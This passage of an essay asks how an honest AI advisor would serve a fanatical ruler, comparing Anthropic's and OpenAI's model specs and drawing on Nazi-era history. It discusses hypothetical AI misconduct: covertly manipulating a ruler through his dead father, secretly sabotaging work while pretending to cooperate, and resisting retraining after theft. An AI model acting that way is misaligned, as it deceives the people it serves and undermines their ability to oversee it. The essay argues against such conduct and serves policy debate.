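| Contested questions | Claude should give balanced information and usually keep its opinions to itself, but state clear evidence plainly | By default, the model should be objective and describe the main views fairly, and it should not push an agenda |
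| Illegitimate power | Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic | OpenAI rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and undermining people's part in civic life |

Under either document, an AI should normally tell a ruler who asks whether the minority is plotting that there is no evidence of it, since this is a question of fact. Anthropic's rule also forbids Claude to suggest a plot through misleading but true statements. OpenAI's rule is easier to get around because explicit instructions can override the default. OpenAI allows this for ordinary reasons, such as letting people play games in which the AI bluffs. Anthropic likewise lets Claude write one-sided essays on request, because nobody takes them for Claude's own opinion. A propaganda office could exploit that permission, though Anthropic's rules against causing harm should stop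 Claude from inciting violence.

In its first Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI told its models not to try to change anyone's mind. In one example, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the approved reply gave the scientific consensus but added that the AI was not there to persuade him. Later versions dropped this rule. An advisor that followed it would have told the ruler once that there was no plot, without trying to convince him.

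The rules on power require the model to judge what is legitimate. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how someone gained power, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they act openly. A general planning a coup would fail this test. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also mentions AI that follows the law, since coups are illegal by definition. But a general who wins can rewrite the law, and an AI that only followed German law would have had no reason to object to the Nuremberg Laws of 1935.

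None of these rules protects an advisor after a ruler takes control of it. Anthropic's training method works with other texts, so he could replace the constitution with his party programme. Anthropic can also change the constitution, and applies it only to its general-access models, not to some models trained for specialised uses. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on extremely difficult questions. He is probably right, but keeping it easy to amend also makes it easy for a bad owner to change.

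Anthropic says that if somebody steals Claude, it should stop helping the thief but should not deceive him, sabotage his work or resist retraining. Nobody can yet verify an AI's values, so Anthropic gives priority to keeping people able to correct a model whose values turn out to be bad. A model that decided for itself whose corrections to accept might decide wrongly. But this means a thief with good engineers could retrain the advisor to affirm his doctrine. He could do the same with an open-weight model without stealing it, since anyone can download it.

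### Good advice for a bad cause

Suppose the ruler doesn't tamper with his honest advisor and trusts it about railways and grain, but still refuses to believe what it says about the minority. Its accurate advice could then help him persecute that minority more effectively.

When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, the Dutch had some of the most accurate population registers in Europe. The Germans used them to find Jews, though the officials who had compiled them before the war had no such purpose. The Germans murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Good records made the killing easier, though historians also point to other causes of the difference, including tighter German control and fewer places to hide.

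Accurate advice might also prevent a war. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists overconfidence as one way fanaticism leads to war. Hitler badly underestimated the Soviet Union. The tank general Heinz Guderian had published a higher estimate of Soviet tank numbers in 1937, and he recalled Hitler telling him in August 1941 that he would probably not have started the war if he had believed that estimate. But in a secret recording from June 1942, Hitler told Finland's commander-in-chief, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that he would have invaded even if he had known how many tanks the Soviets had.

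If Hitler was sincere with Guderian, an honest advisor could have saved tens of millions of lives in the spring of 1941, provided Hitler believed the advice. In November 1942 the same advisor might have persuaded him to let his encircled army break out of Stalingrad, which could have prolonged the war. So whether accurate military advice does good or harm depends on whether the ruler has already started the war.

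A ruler could probably get competent help elsewhere, from his ministers or from an AI that affirms his doctrine but reasons well about practical matters such as railways. An honest advisor might therefore change his mind without making him much more dangerous. This argument is persuasive as long as the honest advisor is about as capable as the alternatives. If it is much more capable, giving it to an unconverted fanatic could be a serious mistake.

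### The power to convert a ruler

An advisor that could talk a man out of beliefs he had killed for would be extremely persuasive, and whoever controlled it could use it to change everyone else's beliefs too. Forethought warns that if AI becomes much better than humans at persuasion, people's beliefs may depend less on the truth and more on what the AI's controllers want them to believe. In experiments, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

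The advisor's makers might also be tempted to manipulate the ruler for his subjects' sake. Suppose he still longs for his dead father's approval. The advisor could bring up the father whenever it argued for an amnesty, and this might save thousands of people. But an AI that secretly steers a head of state is to some extent governing the country, and nobody chose it to. Its next aim might be bad, and nobody would know to stop it. Other rulers who heard about the trick would have good reason to distrust their own advisors.

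To avoid this, an advisor could limit itself to arguments that depend on the facts. Finnveden points to a proposal by Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, to train AI systems to recognise arguments that persuade equally well whether their conclusion is true or false. Bringing up the ruler's father is one such argument, because it would work just as well in favour of a massacre. Showing him the suspects' bank records does depend on the facts, because the records would look different if the men had been paying for weapons.

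Plain facts changed people's minds in the conspiracy experiments, but a full fanatic might ignore factual evidence, such as bank records, and give in to a manipulative remark about his father. An advisor that refuses to manipulate him may therefore let people die whom it could have saved. The best reason to accept that risk is that nobody can build an AI that manipulates only people who deserve it, and only when the AI is right.

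### When a trusted advisor is wrong

Honest experts have supported terrible policies. In July 1933 the Nazi government passed a law requiring the sterilisation of people whom doctors considered hereditarily ill, and doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under it. The law drew on a model law written by the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin, and respected scientists in several countries supported such measures. An honest AI trained on the scientific literature of the time might have told Hitler that some experts disagreed, but it might well have concluded that the policy was sound.

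The better an advisor's record, the harder its remaining mistakes are to challenge. If ignoring it looks like misconduct, an official who has noticed a real error may keep quiet to protect his career. A shared advisor can also spread the same error to many governments at once. Suppose a hundred governments each use a different advisor with a 5% chance of being wrong about some question. If the errors are independent, about five governments will get bad advice. If they all use the same AI and get the same answer, there is a 95% chance that none of them will get bad advice and a 5% chance that all of them will.

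Moral questions are especially difficult because nobody can check the answers the way they can check a weather forecast. A developer might train an AI by having philosophers rate its arguments, but this rewards arguments that philosophers find convincing, and some of those will be wrong. An AI trained this way could give a ruler a convincing argument for a mistaken view of what criminals deserve, and it would still be honest if it believed the argument.

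An advisor can reduce the danger by showing its evidence, saying how confident it is, and favouring decisions that the ruler can reverse. If the ruler frees a guilty prisoner on its mistaken advice, he may be able to arrest the man again, but he cannot undo the execution of an innocent one. The ruler might reply that a freed assassin could kill him before being rearrested, and an honest advisor would have to admit that this is possible.

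### Telling the truth without helping

An advisor could refuse to help with the persecution and still answer questions about it. It would remain honest, because openly declining a task deceives no one.

However, facts and practical help are hard to separate. "Where does this family live?" is a factual question, but the answer could get the family killed. "How can I release the prisoners without looking weak?" is a request for practical help that an advisor should be glad to give. A more useful rule would depend on what the ruler could do with the answer. The advisor could tell him that there is no plot, how many people a deportation would probably kill, and how much grain would be lost. It would refuse to find addresses or schedule the trains. A harvest forecast falls in between, because he could use it to feed either the cities or an invading army.

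The AI also has to refuse openly, which can be less effective than pretending to cooperate. René Carmille, who ran France's statistical service during the German occupation, reportedly prevented its punch-card machines from recording who was Jewish while he appeared to cooperate. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau the following year. An honest AI could have declined the job, but it could not have secretly sabotaged it. Anthropic specifically asks Claude not to hand over deliberately weakened work while pretending to do its best. Carmille's deception gained time, whereas the Germans would have known immediately to find someone else if he had openly refused.

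A ruler could also use two AIs. He could get accurate facts from the honest one and give them to an obedient one that schedules the trains. The honest advisor's refusal to help would then hinder him very little. It would hinder him much more if no other AI could do the work nearly as well, which is also when the advisor's help would do the most harm.

He might take a refusal as a sign that an enemy controls the advisor. To make this less likely, the advisor could tell him on its first day what kinds of help it will not give to anyone. If he had no plans against the minority yet, he might accept those terms to get its forecasts.
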